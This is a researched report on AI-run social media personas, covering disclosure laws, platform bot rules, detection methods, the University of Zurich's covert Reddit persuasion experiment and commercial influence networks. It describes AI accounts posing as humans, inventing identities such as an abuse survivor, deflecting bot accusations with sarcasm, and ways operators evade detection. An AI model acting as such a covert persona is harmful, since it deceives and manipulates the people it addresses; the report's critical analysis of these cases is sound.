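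A company that buys an agent is a user, so in variants A and B it would owe its followers nothing under Article 31, even if it had ordered the human personas. Its supplier must give notice, but on a strict reading only to the company, which already knows the agent is AI. The supplier must also label the output, but the Act doesn't require the company to keep that label when the agent posts. If the company had built the agent itself, an official could argue that the company was providing an AI service to its followers, but that would be a very broad reading of "service", since they never asked for one. The hobbyist in variant C would probably be a user as well.

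The maximum fine for failing to give advance notice is 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Chambers. However, the day before the Act took effect, Yoo (2026) reported that the government had promised a grace period of at least one year for both investigations and fines, so it will last until at least 22 January 2027. An IAPP article criticised the delay and quoted the science ministry's stated aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

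### The cost to anonymity and dissent

The main objection to China's design is that a system for tracing bots can also trace people. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) require AI services that generate synthetic media or text to verify their users' identities, and social networks must verify them again. The hidden label then connects a file to the service that made it. Police could find the maker of a satirical video as quickly as the source of AI-generated fake news. Researchers quoted by Xinhua say the time needed to trace responsibility in one fake news investigation fell from an average of 72 hours to 12.

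China introduced a national online identity in July 2025. Under the Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), the state issues a code of letters and digits that people can use to verify their identity to a website without showing their name. Platforms get less personal information, but the state still knows whose code it is. Michael Caster of the free speech group Article 19, quoted in Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China's New Internet Law Raises Privacy Fears for 1 Billion Users* (2025), sees the system as an attempt to silence critics by further reducing online anonymity. A ministry official replied that it offers secure and convenient verification. But in 2022 a police database with the personal information of one billion people leaked, according to RNZ (2025).

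To limit one operator to a few accounts, a platform needs to know which accounts have the same owner, but not who the owner is. Personhood credentials are meant to let platforms enforce such limits without identifying the owner. South Korea required real-name checks on large websites from 2007, but its Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012.

India's labels do not reveal anyone's name, but the amendment that requires them endangers dissent in another way. It cut the time platforms have to obey a government or court order from 36 hours to three. EFF had warned that platforms would have little reason to investigate even under the 72-hour limit in California's early drafts. The shorter deadlines apply to all content, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026), so a human critic's written posts can be removed faster than before. Written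 posts by AI personas still need no label.

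## Platform rules on automated accounts

Social networks can ban undisclosed bots without proving that anyone meant to deceive, because users accept the rules when they open an account. The First Amendment doesn't prevent these bans, because it binds only governments. On X, Facebook and LinkedIn, the accounts in the forty-account example would break the rules from the first day, while they are still posting about lentil soup. If the network caught them, the company running them would lose the accounts and their followers but would not pay a fine. However, networks have trouble detecting bots that behave like people.

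### Rules on accounts

The table compares the main rules in late 2026.

| Platform | Is automation allowed? | Is a bot label compulsory? | Can one operator hold many accounts? | What happens on breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes, through its official channel for software | Yes, with the operator's name | Up to ten, for different purposes | Less reach, a locked account or suspension |
| Reddit | Yes, within its rules | Yes | Yes, but not to rig votes | A human check, restrictions or removal |
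| Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Only with Meta's permission | No general bot label | One personal account on Facebook, several on Instagram | Restrictions, suspension or removal of a whole network |
| TikTok | Not by unapproved scripts | No, only labels on realistic AI media | Yes, but not to mislead people | Removal of posts or a ban |
| LinkedIn | Not without LinkedIn's permission | No, because members must be real people | No | Restriction or closure of the account |
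| Bluesky | Yes | No, but its guidance for developers recommends one | Yes | A warning label, suspension or removal |
| Mastodon | Each server decides | Each server decides | Each server decides | Limits or suspension by the server's moderators |

X has the most detailed rules. Its *Automation rules*, last updated in April 2026, allow a bot to post news, weather reports or jokes, but only through the API, X's official channel for outside software. Operators may not automate likes, follow people in bulk, or send replies to strangers whose posts contain a certain keyword. A bot may reply once each time somebody contacts it, and following the bot does not count as contact. An operator who wants AI to write the replies needs X's written approval first.

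X's developer guidelines also require every automated account that uses the API to switch on an "Automated" label, name its operator in its biography and link to an account that a human manages. Even an approved AI bot may not impersonate a human. These rules go further than California's 2019 law, which lets a bot's operator stay anonymous. They give followers roughly what the European Commission wants from AI agents, and they do not depend on whether the AI Act supports the Commission's position, which is in doubt. The labelling rule is easy to miss because X's *About automated account labels* attributes it to the automation rules, but the April 2026 text of those rules does not mention a label.

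A separate policy, X's *Authenticity* (2025), bans "manufactured identities" used for disruptive or deceptive behaviour, and gives AI-generated profile photos as one example. It allows pseudonyms and lets one user run up to ten accounts for different purposes. If someone breaks the rules with several accounts, X may ask them to choose one to keep, and may suspend the rest.

The forty accounts would break most of these rules. They have no labels, they exceed the limit by thirty, and they reply to strangers without X's approval. The company could nominally meet the limit by dividing them among four employees, but the accounts would still be unlabelled and would all serve the same purpose.

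Whether the company ordered the personas also matters little, because X holds users responsible for whatever happens through their accounts, including the actions of any outside application they connect. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) adds that, from 9 October 2026, users are responsible for features that act autonomously on their behalf. The ban on fake personas refers to deception, but the ban on unauthorised automation does not require it. The company in variants A and B would therefore lose its accounts, and so would the hobbyist in variant C, who never saw the twelfth month's posts.

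X has at times threatened to be stricter than its written rules. In February 2026, as people were connecting OpenClaw agents to their accounts, its head of product, Nikita Bier, warned that if no human was tapping the screen, X would probably suspend the account and all linked accounts, even if the owner was only experimenting. According to vc.ru's *На фоне популярности ИИ-агента OpenClaw соцсеть X объявила о борьбе с автоматизациями*, Bier promised not to punish legitimate agents that used the official API, but said X needed time to learn to tell them apart from spam.

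Under Reddit's current system, introduced in March 2026, automated accounts carry an [App] label on their profiles, and those built with Reddit's own tools carry a "Developer Platform App" label. Developers can register a bot to get the label, and Reddit also labels bots it has identified itself (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026). Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told users in an announcement that when they see the label, "you know you're interacting with a machine, not a person" (quoted in Social Media Today). If an unlabelled account shows signs of automation, Reddit may ask for proof that a person is behind it and may restrict the account if it receives none.

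An account with no label belongs either to a person or to a bot that Reddit has not found, though users might conclude from Huffman's statement that it must belong to a person. Reddit is trying to reduce the number of undetected bots by restricting its public API and moving outside apps onto its own developer platform, according to The Next Web (2026). These changes should make bots with honest operators easier to label, but they do not affect a bot that operates the website through an ordinary browser, as a person would.

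Meta relies more on real identity. Facebook expects people to have one personal account under the name they use in everyday life, though Instagram is looser. Meta's main rule against networks of personas is its ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* defines as sophisticated deception by adversarial groups that use false identities. The ban applies whatever the accounts talk about, so it can cover selling shoes as well as politics. When Meta finds such a network, it removes the fake accounts, Pages and Groups directly involved, but may leave up genuine communities that the network had infiltrated. Facebook can also remove each of the shoe company's forty runner accounts simply for being fake, even if the company argues that they are neither sophisticated nor adversarial.

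LinkedIn is the strictest of the seven platforms. Its user agreement forbids false identities and the use of unauthorised software to post, comment or send messages, and it limits each member to one account. TikTok's terms forbid scripts that interact with the service without permission. Its disclosure rules apply to realistic AI-made images, audio and video.

Mastodon is free software that runs on thousands of independent servers, and the people who run each server set its rules. The software includes a setting that marks a profile as automated, which some servers require bots to use. If a bot is banned, its operator can move it to a more tolerant server or start a new one, although other servers can then block everything from that server. Bluesky also allows bots, and in its guidance it asks developers to label them and to have them interact only with people who have tagged them. These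 two networks give disclosed bots the most freedom, but someone running a hidden persona would ignore the guidance.

### Labels on AI-made posts

Several platforms also have rules about AI-made content, which apply to humans as well as bots. Facebook requires users to label posts that contain realistic AI-made images, video or sound, and it tightened its rules on 2 December 2026. If Meta detects such a post without a label, Facebook now stops recommending it and notifies the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). Creators who repeatedly fail to label their posts face restrictions on their whole profile or Page. Instagram made a similar change.

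The new policy comes close to a rule about personas. Facebook has replaced its "AI Creator" label with an "AI-generated Page" tag, and will limit the reach of Pages that regularly show an AI-generated person without it. A virtual influencer who appears in every picture would need the tag. The forty accounts might not, because they are meant to look like ordinary personal profiles. An account that shows its invented face only in the profile picture also may not count as "regularly" posting an AI-generated person. Limited reach is a much milder penalty than removal, which is how Facebook treats fake accounts.

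X is working on automatic labels that would tell readers whether and how AI contributed to a post. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that the labels would also explain why the system flagged a post, partly so that creators can correct mistakes and X can train the system on their replies. False labels could annoy people who wrote their own posts, as they already do on Weibo and Rednote in China.

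Reddit, by contrast, monitors AI-made content across the site but lets each community set its own standard, because many people now use AI tools to write. Reddit wants to establish whether there is a person behind the account, so somebody who pastes a chatbot's answers into Reddit all day counts as a human user, unless a community's own rules forbid it. Facebook's rule, like India's, doesn't cover bots that post only text and real photographs, because they have nothing to label.

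### The Notre Dame test

In 2024, researchers at the University of Notre Dame tested whether platforms enforced their rules on bots. They read the policies of Facebook, Instagram, Threads, LinkedIn, Mastodon, Reddit, TikTok and X, then tried to run a bot on each. The bots used Selenium, which automates a web browser, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o to write text and DALL-E 3 to make pictures. Student interns with a high-school education and little training were able to launch them.

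The researchers published a harmless test post on all eight platforms. Meta's services were the most difficult, and the team got three suspensions before its fourth attempt worked. TikTok was modestly difficult because it often showed CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to screen out software. Paul Brenner, the study's senior author, said Reddit, Mastodon and X presented no difficulty. All the accounts and posts were still online when the researchers published their results.

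The result is most embarrassing for X, whose current rules allow permanent suspension for this kind of browser automation. On Mastodon, a bot that gets through may not be breaking any rule. The test showed that the platforms did not reliably stop bots at the outset, but one harmless post gives a platform very little to detect. The test could not show how long a bot would survive if it posted every day, argued with people or tried to sell them something. The University of Zurich's undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit, which posted for months, are better evidence of that.

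The test is also old. GPT-4o is several generations behind current models, and X and Reddit have both introduced checks for suspected bots since the test. No newer test appears to cover as many platforms. The result of such a test would be hard to predict because both the bots and the checks have improved.

### How platforms look for bots

Platforms first look at an account's behaviour. Signs such as unusually rapid posting or technical irregularities trigger Reddit's human checks, according to Jacobs in *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification*. Platforms can also compare accounts. Several accounts that log in from the same address, publish nearly identical text or always act within seconds of each other probably have one operator.

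When a platform is unsure whether an account is automated, it can challenge the user. X may lock a suspicious account until the user supplies a phone number or solves a puzzle. Since October 2026, it has also been able to ask the user to submit a selfie video or unlock a phone with a face or fingerprint (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*).

Accounts run by language models are harder to detect than scripted bots because they don't repeat the same text and can answer questions a script could not, such as a follower's question about last week's race. Timing is also a less useful signal, because an operator can have the software act at irregular intervals and stop at night. The MJ Rathbun agent's 59 hours of regular activity would have given it away, but its operator wasn't trying to hide it.

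The bot detector Botometer and software designed to recognise AI-written text both failed to detect the fox8 network in 2023. Menczer and colleagues' only evidence was ChatGPT refusals that the accounts had posted by mistake, and a simple filter for the phrase "as an AI language model" would have removed most of them. An operator could also have used an open model retrained never to refuse.

Menczer believes there are many more networks like fox8. That is plausible, but researchers can't use this method to estimate how many, because it finds only careless operators and would miss a network with a good filter.

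Weaker signals also increase the share of flagged accounts that belong to humans. Suppose a network has 100 million accounts, of which 2 million are bots, and a detector catches 90 percent of the bots while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the humans. It flags 1.8 million bots and 980,000 people, so about a third of the flagged accounts belong to humans. If the bots improve and the detector catches only 30 percent of them, it still flags 980,000 people but only 600,000 bots, so most of the flagged accounts belong to humans.

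A platform that suspended every account it flagged would then suspend more people than bots. This helps explain why X and Reddit ask suspicious accounts to prove that a human runs them before taking action, and why a persona that raises no suspicion may never have to.

Menczer's group now looks for coordination between accounts. Accounts with a common goal tend to show patterns in when they post, whom they connect with and how their stories develop, even when their words differ. If one operator runs forty accounts that discuss running and cooking for eleven months, this approach has a good chance of finding them in the twelfth month, when they all begin to recommend the same shoes. It is less likely to find them earlier, because they post at different times and look like any other forty people. Their logins could reveal the connection, but a careful operator can route each account through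 a different internet connection.

Spammers also adjust once a platform acts. In July 2026, X posted live updates for 24 hours on its campaign against chatbot spam. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) describes how the spam evolved and how X countered it. Such spam is easier to combat than a persistent persona because it appears in bulk and annoys people, who then report it.

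### Moltbook

On Moltbook, a forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in January 2026, the concern is that people may be posing as bots. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, while people watch. Many of the first members were OpenClaw agents whose owners wanted to see them talk to one another. Some posts about consciousness or hiding from humans attracted wide attention, and readers began to ask whether humans had written them.

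Researchers at the security company Wiz found in early February that about 17,000 people were behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to check whether a supposed agent was an AI or a person running a script. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. The site's terms after the purchase make people responsible for whatever their agents do, similar to X's rule.

Proving that no human is involved is harder than proving that one is, because a selfie video shows that somebody was present at a particular moment, but no test rules out human involvement. Even a genuine agent may be posting what its owner dictated. California's bot law raises the same difficulty because it depends on whether a post is "the result of a person". On Moltbook, failing to detect human involvement misleads readers about AI, because they may take a human's joke about a machine uprising for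 an agent's own idea.

### What platforms gain and lose from bots

Platforms earn money from activity, including activity by bots. Brenner points out that a platform's marketing revenue is based partly on its number of accounts, and wants US legislation that would require platforms to identify which accounts are human. Menczer says platforms now pay users for popular posts whether or not a person wrote them, and wants to restrict those payments when the engagement is fake. X also offers its own bot accounts, based on its Grok model, and Hutchinson thinks this may have made X's bot problem worse.

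But bots can also drive away paying customers. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), a critical commentary that cites Reddit's earnings release, reports that advertising brought in $847 million of the company's $895 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Advertisers want people to see their ads, and AI companies that license Reddit's posts want to know what people think. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* quotes a member of a forum for Reddit's investors who called bots "genuinely the only 'problem' with Reddit". Digg, a smaller rival, shut down its app in early 2026 because it could not control bots.

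These incentives favour removing the bots that advertisers and users notice, but they are much weaker for a convincing persona. Reddit tells advertisers that it filters out invalid traffic, which deals with software that loads or clicks on ads. But the followers of the forty accounts are real people, so their ad views while reading about the invented runner's knee injury are valid traffic, and the platform earns as much from them as it would if the runner existed.

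Hidden promotion is also cheap. Novaknown estimates that a company could spend about 40 cents, at 2 cents a vote, to bring a planted Reddit post into the upvote range of posts that chatbots quote. The price comes from a seller's website, and the votes might not survive Reddit's checks, but even a hundred times that cost would be small for an advertiser.

Platforms say they remove enormous numbers of bots. X told British lawmakers that it had suspended around 800 million accounts in twelve months for manipulation and spam, according to TechNave's *X suspended 800 million accounts in a year to combat spam and manipulation*. Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone sees them. The effort is clearly real, but the totals depend on both how well a platform detects bots and how many accounts spammers open, and one spammer can open thousands. The totals also don't show how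 many bots remain.

Someone outside the company would have to examine a random sample of accounts, including login records that only the platform holds, to find out how many undisclosed automated accounts remain. Menczer wants regulation to restore researchers' access to platform data. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess the risk of inauthentic use. Outside the EU, a platform that looked harder for AI personas would have to pay for the search and might have to report fewer users as a result.

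## The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, without telling anyone there. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders because of a reply awards it a "delta", and the researchers counted deltas to measure how persuasive AI could be. Members learned of the experiment on 26 April 2025, when the forum's moderators announced it in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

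### How the accounts worked

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unsigned draft that they later withdrew. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.

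The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. Another model judged the replies in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. A researcher read each comment to check that it was not harmful.

*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes instructions that prohibited the model from lying about "facts and real events" but allowed it to "make up a persona" and describe past experiences. These instructions conflict, because inventing a past experience means lying about real events. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* documents one account that claimed to be a man who had been a victim of statutory rape at 15, another that wrote as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third that claimed to work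 at a domestic violence shelter. If the review worked as the researchers described, a human approved all three comments.

In the profiling prompt, the researchers also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, and said it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The prompt appears in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

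Invented identities were common. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. About 43 percent contained a first-person claim to an identity, and 65 percent appealed to personal experience, while only 4 percent cited formal credentials. A language model classified the comments, so the percentages are approximate. In earlier research on the forum, most human counterarguments made no claim to authority.

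The researchers told the forum that they had started with 34 accounts, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, which hid their posts from other users. The remaining 13 made 10 to 15 posts a day, out of about 7,000 on the forum. The 10 to 15 posts must be their combined output, since the moderators counted about 1,700 comments over four months.

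The 1,532 archived comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so an account usually made one argument to a stranger and moved on, rather than acting as a fully persistent persona. The experiment therefore tested persuasion by a convincing stranger and has little bearing on trust that an account builds up over months.

### What the figures show

| Source of the comments | What it had to work with | Share that earned a delta | 95 percent confidence interval |
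|---|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, personalised | The post and guesses about the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, community aligned | The post, after training on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | Whatever they knew | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers assigned posts to the three AI conditions at random, so they could compare those conditions fairly. Personalised replies, which drew on the researchers' profiles of people's ethnicity and politics, did about one percentage point better than generic ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

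The human figure is much less useful because it does not come from a control group. It covers ordinary direct replies to posts, including careless ones, while each AI reply was chosen over 15 others. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individual members who had commented at least 30 times. Personalised replies ranked in the 99th percentile of all these members, and in the 98th percentile of those who had earned many deltas.

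Even that comparison leaves out the AI's freedom to invent a life story. Willison points out that this may give any debater, human or machine, an advantage over those who stick to the truth, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of lying. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) observes that some of the "human" comments may also have come from AI. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* criticises the researchers for not controlling for other bots, trolls, deleted posts or how the delta system works.

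The accounts commented on 1,061 posts in the period the draft covers, but the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478. This could matter a great deal, because if people tended to delete posts when a discussion went badly, excluding them would raise the AI's success rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a rate of just under 8 percent. That is still above the human baseline, but less than half the rate for personalised replies.

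Nobody is likely to settle these questions, because the researchers never published a full paper and the released comments are not labeled by experimental condition. The AI plausibly did better than a typical member. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that this fits the results of laboratory experiments. But the draft's claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people is too poorly supported to rely on.

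A delta is also an easy test of persuasion. The poster has asked for counterarguments and awards the delta in public, and the researchers did not check whether the new opinion lasted. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment with 3,160 participants. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against some participants' view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

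On r/changemyview, users knew that commenters were trying to persuade them but not that some were AIs, so the setting was closer to Kalla's open conversation. Accounts that occasionally slip an opinion into chat about running might be much less persuasive. However, Kalla's participants were using a chatbot, and a persona that passes for a human friend might have more influence than a chatbot does.

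### The dispute over ethics

The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible. "An unaware setting was necessary," they wrote on Reddit, because people who have agreed to take part do not behave as they would when a malicious bot approaches them. They also considered the risk low, since posters on the forum ask for opposing arguments and a human had checked every comment. They maintained that they had honoured the spirit of the forum's rule against undisclosed AI in a reply reproduced in Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

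The researchers were right that a label would have changed what they were measuring. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), also funded by the University of Zurich, got results from a bot openly disclosed as AI, but it studied the variety of arguments, not covert persuasion. The moderators pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum. That method deceives nobody, but it can't show how a real poster would respond.

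None of this explains why the researchers did not ask the moderators, who could have kept the experiment secret from individual members. The CMV Mod Team wrote that it would have refused, but a likely refusal is a poor reason not to ask. The researchers could have looked for a forum whose members were willing to accept some unidentified AI accounts for a few months. Those members would have been warier than usual, making the test less realistic but still informative.

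The false identities are harder to defend than the missing label. Testing whether hidden AI can persuade people requires an account to conceal that it is AI, but not to pose as a rape victim. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) lists the marginalised groups the accounts impersonated, the forum's members and other scientists among those the researchers wronged. The invented stories also weakened the study because they made the comparison with honest human debaters unfair.

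Research ethics sometimes permits deception. Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* explains that a review board may relax the usual requirements if the board, rather than the researchers, judges the risk to be minimal. Zurich's ethics committee could only advise. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" in April 2024 and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers disregarded at least the last recommendation. The moderators add that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

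The university at first defended the project, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. It also gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised that its committee would coordinate with online communities before such experiments. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they later apologised in full and stopped using the data. The university never named them, but one told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

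### Which rules applied

California's 2019 bot law would not have covered the experiment, because the researchers were not trying to sell anything or influence a vote. They fairly clearly met the law's other conditions. They said they needed people to mistake the accounts for humans, and a researcher had read the rape survivor's story, which was false. New Jersey's law would not have applied either, for the same reason as California's.

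The human check creates a second difficulty in California. If approving a post is enough to make it "the result of a person", the accounts were not bots. The researchers could have used the same check to argue that the accounts were not autonomous enough to fall under California's failed AB 410. It would be strange if a reviewer's approval of posts about invented trauma exempted the accounts from disclosure.

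Article 50 of the EU AI Act did not yet apply in 2025. A team that repeated the experiment now would probably rely on the Act's research exclusion. The Zurich system seems to fit the exclusion, since the team built it for one study and had no product to promote. An authority might object that the European Commission's example of a conversation test presumably involves people who know they are being tested. The Commission's guidelines do not settle whether the exclusion covers unwitting members of the public.

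Without the exclusion, the team would probably count as the system's provider and would have to disclose that the accounts were AI. Human screening would not remove this duty, because the models still wrote the comments. Comments on subjects such as immigration would also need a text label, since an anonymous team that approved fictional biographies could hardly claim the exemption for reviewed text.

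On a Chinese network, the researchers would have had to declare every comment as AI-generated. The Indian and South Korean rules would probably have required nothing of them.

The experiment most clearly broke the forum's own rule against undisclosed AI content and bots, which applied from the first comment, whatever the researchers intended and whether or not a human had checked the text. A moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that the accounts also broke Reddit's site-wide rule against deceptively impersonating "an individual or an entity". The moderator was probably right, but the researchers could have answered that an invented person is not an individual anyone can impersonate.

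Jaidka and Ahmed doubt that disclosure rules alone can deal with such accounts, because the comments also gained credibility in other ways, such as citing outside sources. Labeling the accounts as AI would not make those citations less persuasive to readers who judged them on their merits. But it would discredit a claim to have worked in a shelter, and false claims of that kind upset people on the forum most.

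Compliance with the forum's rule depended on detection, which only partly worked. Reddit hid 21 accounts early on without discovering the experiment behind them, and the other 13 were still active when the moderators made their announcement. The researchers wrote in their draft that no user had raised concerns that AI was writing the comments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because members who suspected a bot earlier may have hesitated to mention it in public. The moderators had to explain in their announcement that Rule 3, one of the forum's rules on comments, did not prevent members from discussing these fake accounts.

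The moderators found out only because the researchers wrote to them on 17 March 2025, after collecting their data, as a disclosure step in the study's ethics protocol. The moderators then waited almost six weeks for the university to deal with their complaint before they told members. The forum's rule gave them grounds to act against the accounts, but they learned which accounts were involved from the researchers' disclosure. The company in the forty-account example would have no such disclosure step and no reason to send anyone a list of its accounts.

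## Commercial and state-linked networks of AI-run personas

The University of Zurich researchers eventually told the forum's moderators which accounts were theirs, but businesses that run AI personas for paying clients have no reason to identify their accounts. The public knows about the networks below mostly because an AI developer examined its customers' prompts, internal documents leaked or a hacker broke in. The evidence is uneven because a developer sees what an operator asked for but little of how followers reacted, while a leaked company document may show only what the company hoped to sell.

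### A hundred political personas for hire

In April 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had banned a customer who used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for political clients. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), each account had a persona with its own political alignment. Claude kept the personas consistent and wrote their replies. It also decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, which Anthropic considered the most novel part of the operation.

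People chose the clients and the political aims. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the accounts supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state campaigns but did not confirm that any state was involved.

The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. The operator apparently didn't mind, because it had the accounts promote moderate views through long-term contact. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the accounts' ages, so it is unclear how long that contact lasted. The user count doesn't show how many people replied or changed their minds. Anthropic found the operation with software that summarises large numbers of conversations and flags harmful requests.

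If someone accused one of the operator's personas of being a bot, it was supposed to answer with humour or sarcasm, according to Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*. California's failed bill AB 410 would have required a truthful answer when someone asked. The state's 2019 law would have applied only if the operator was deceiving Californians to influence an election or make a sale, and all the clients were outside the United States. Article 50 of the EU AI Act was not yet in force, but under it an operator who built such a system around Claude could count as the system's provider and would then have to disclose the AI from the first reply.

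Intent would be easy to prove because the operator wanted human personas, as the company did in variant A of the forty-account example. But the accounts may have approached strangers whom no human chose.

### GoLaxy

According to Defense One (2025), a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the Beijing company GoLaxy in 2010. The evidence about GoLaxy comes from what appear to be its internal documents, which two Vanderbilt University researchers, Goldstein and Benson, released in *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The Record, Goldstein used a language model to analyze the Mandarin text and found plans for a large number of AI personas designed to win people's trust.

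According to Lawfare's summary, the papers describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. If that is accurate, people set the political goal, and the software works out what might persuade each person and writes messages to match. Lawfare links the company to operations during Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election. The Hong Kong operation took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so it is probably weak evidence of what personas run by today's language models can do.

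GoLaxy denies that it built a bot network or tools for profiling individuals, and says no government agency controls it. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) printed the denial with an essay in which Goldstein and Benson call AI-driven propaganda "operational". But a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database attributes the claims about influencing opinion to the company, which had an obvious reason to impress its customers. Press coverage of the documents gives no reliable figures for the number of accounts, their lifespan or their reach. The documents are good evidence that GoLaxy wanted to sell AI personas, but they do little to show that the personas worked.

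GoLaxy's denial of government control may also matter less than it seems. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a Chinese system in which private companies carry out censorship, surveillance and propaganda as a business. A disclosure law in Taiwan or the United States could cover such a company, but a court there would struggle to collect a fine from it.

### Doublespeed

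Doublespeed, an American start-up, is the closest commercial match for the forty accounts. It sells companies the use of AI-generated influencers on TikTok, and its investors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. 404 Media reported that in late 2025 a hacker broke into Doublespeed's systems and gained control of about 1,100 phones that ran the influencers' accounts.

The hacker supplied a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts, about half of which were promoting products such as language apps, supplements and dating apps. Most of those did not disclose that their posts were advertisements, according to Wilkins in *Hacker Busts Startup Running Huge Web of AI-Generated “Influencers” on Instagram*. (Despite the headline, the accounts were on TikTok.) One persona, "Chloe Davis", had published about 200 posts in which an AI-generated woman promoted a massage roller. The reports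 do not include viewing figures or the accounts' ages.

The startup used AI to create the accounts and posts, and a human did the last 5 percent as "touch up" work, according to 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*. The accounts are probably still automated enough for California's 2019 law to cover them, but the startup could argue that a human finished every post. That argument would not work against the Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake testimonials, which applies however a business produces them.

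Undisclosed advertisements break TikTok's terms, but Wilkins saw no sign that TikTok had acted against Doublespeed. The hacker said he had reported the security flaw to Doublespeed on 31 October and still had access when the story appeared. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* describes how the company was still operating when a hacker broke in again and tried to make its accounts insult its investor.

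### A French advertising agency and other cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces a network of about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The websites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of journalists who did not exist. Each website was paired with an account on X, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the articles and spread them.

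Most of the fake accounts dated from June and July 2025. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so these accounts were probably at least four months old when the agency lost access to Claude. Anthropic could ban the agency from Claude but could not delete its accounts on X.

Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real news stories, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The agency set the format and the political angle. This network was larger than the one from 2025 but seems to have left fewer decisions to the AI, since Anthropic does not describe Claude as choosing what the X accounts did. The network took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying, and Anthropic could not identify the customers.

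Anthropic found the agency during a wider investigation into influence operations. One clue was that several of the agency's websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible reaction from real people.

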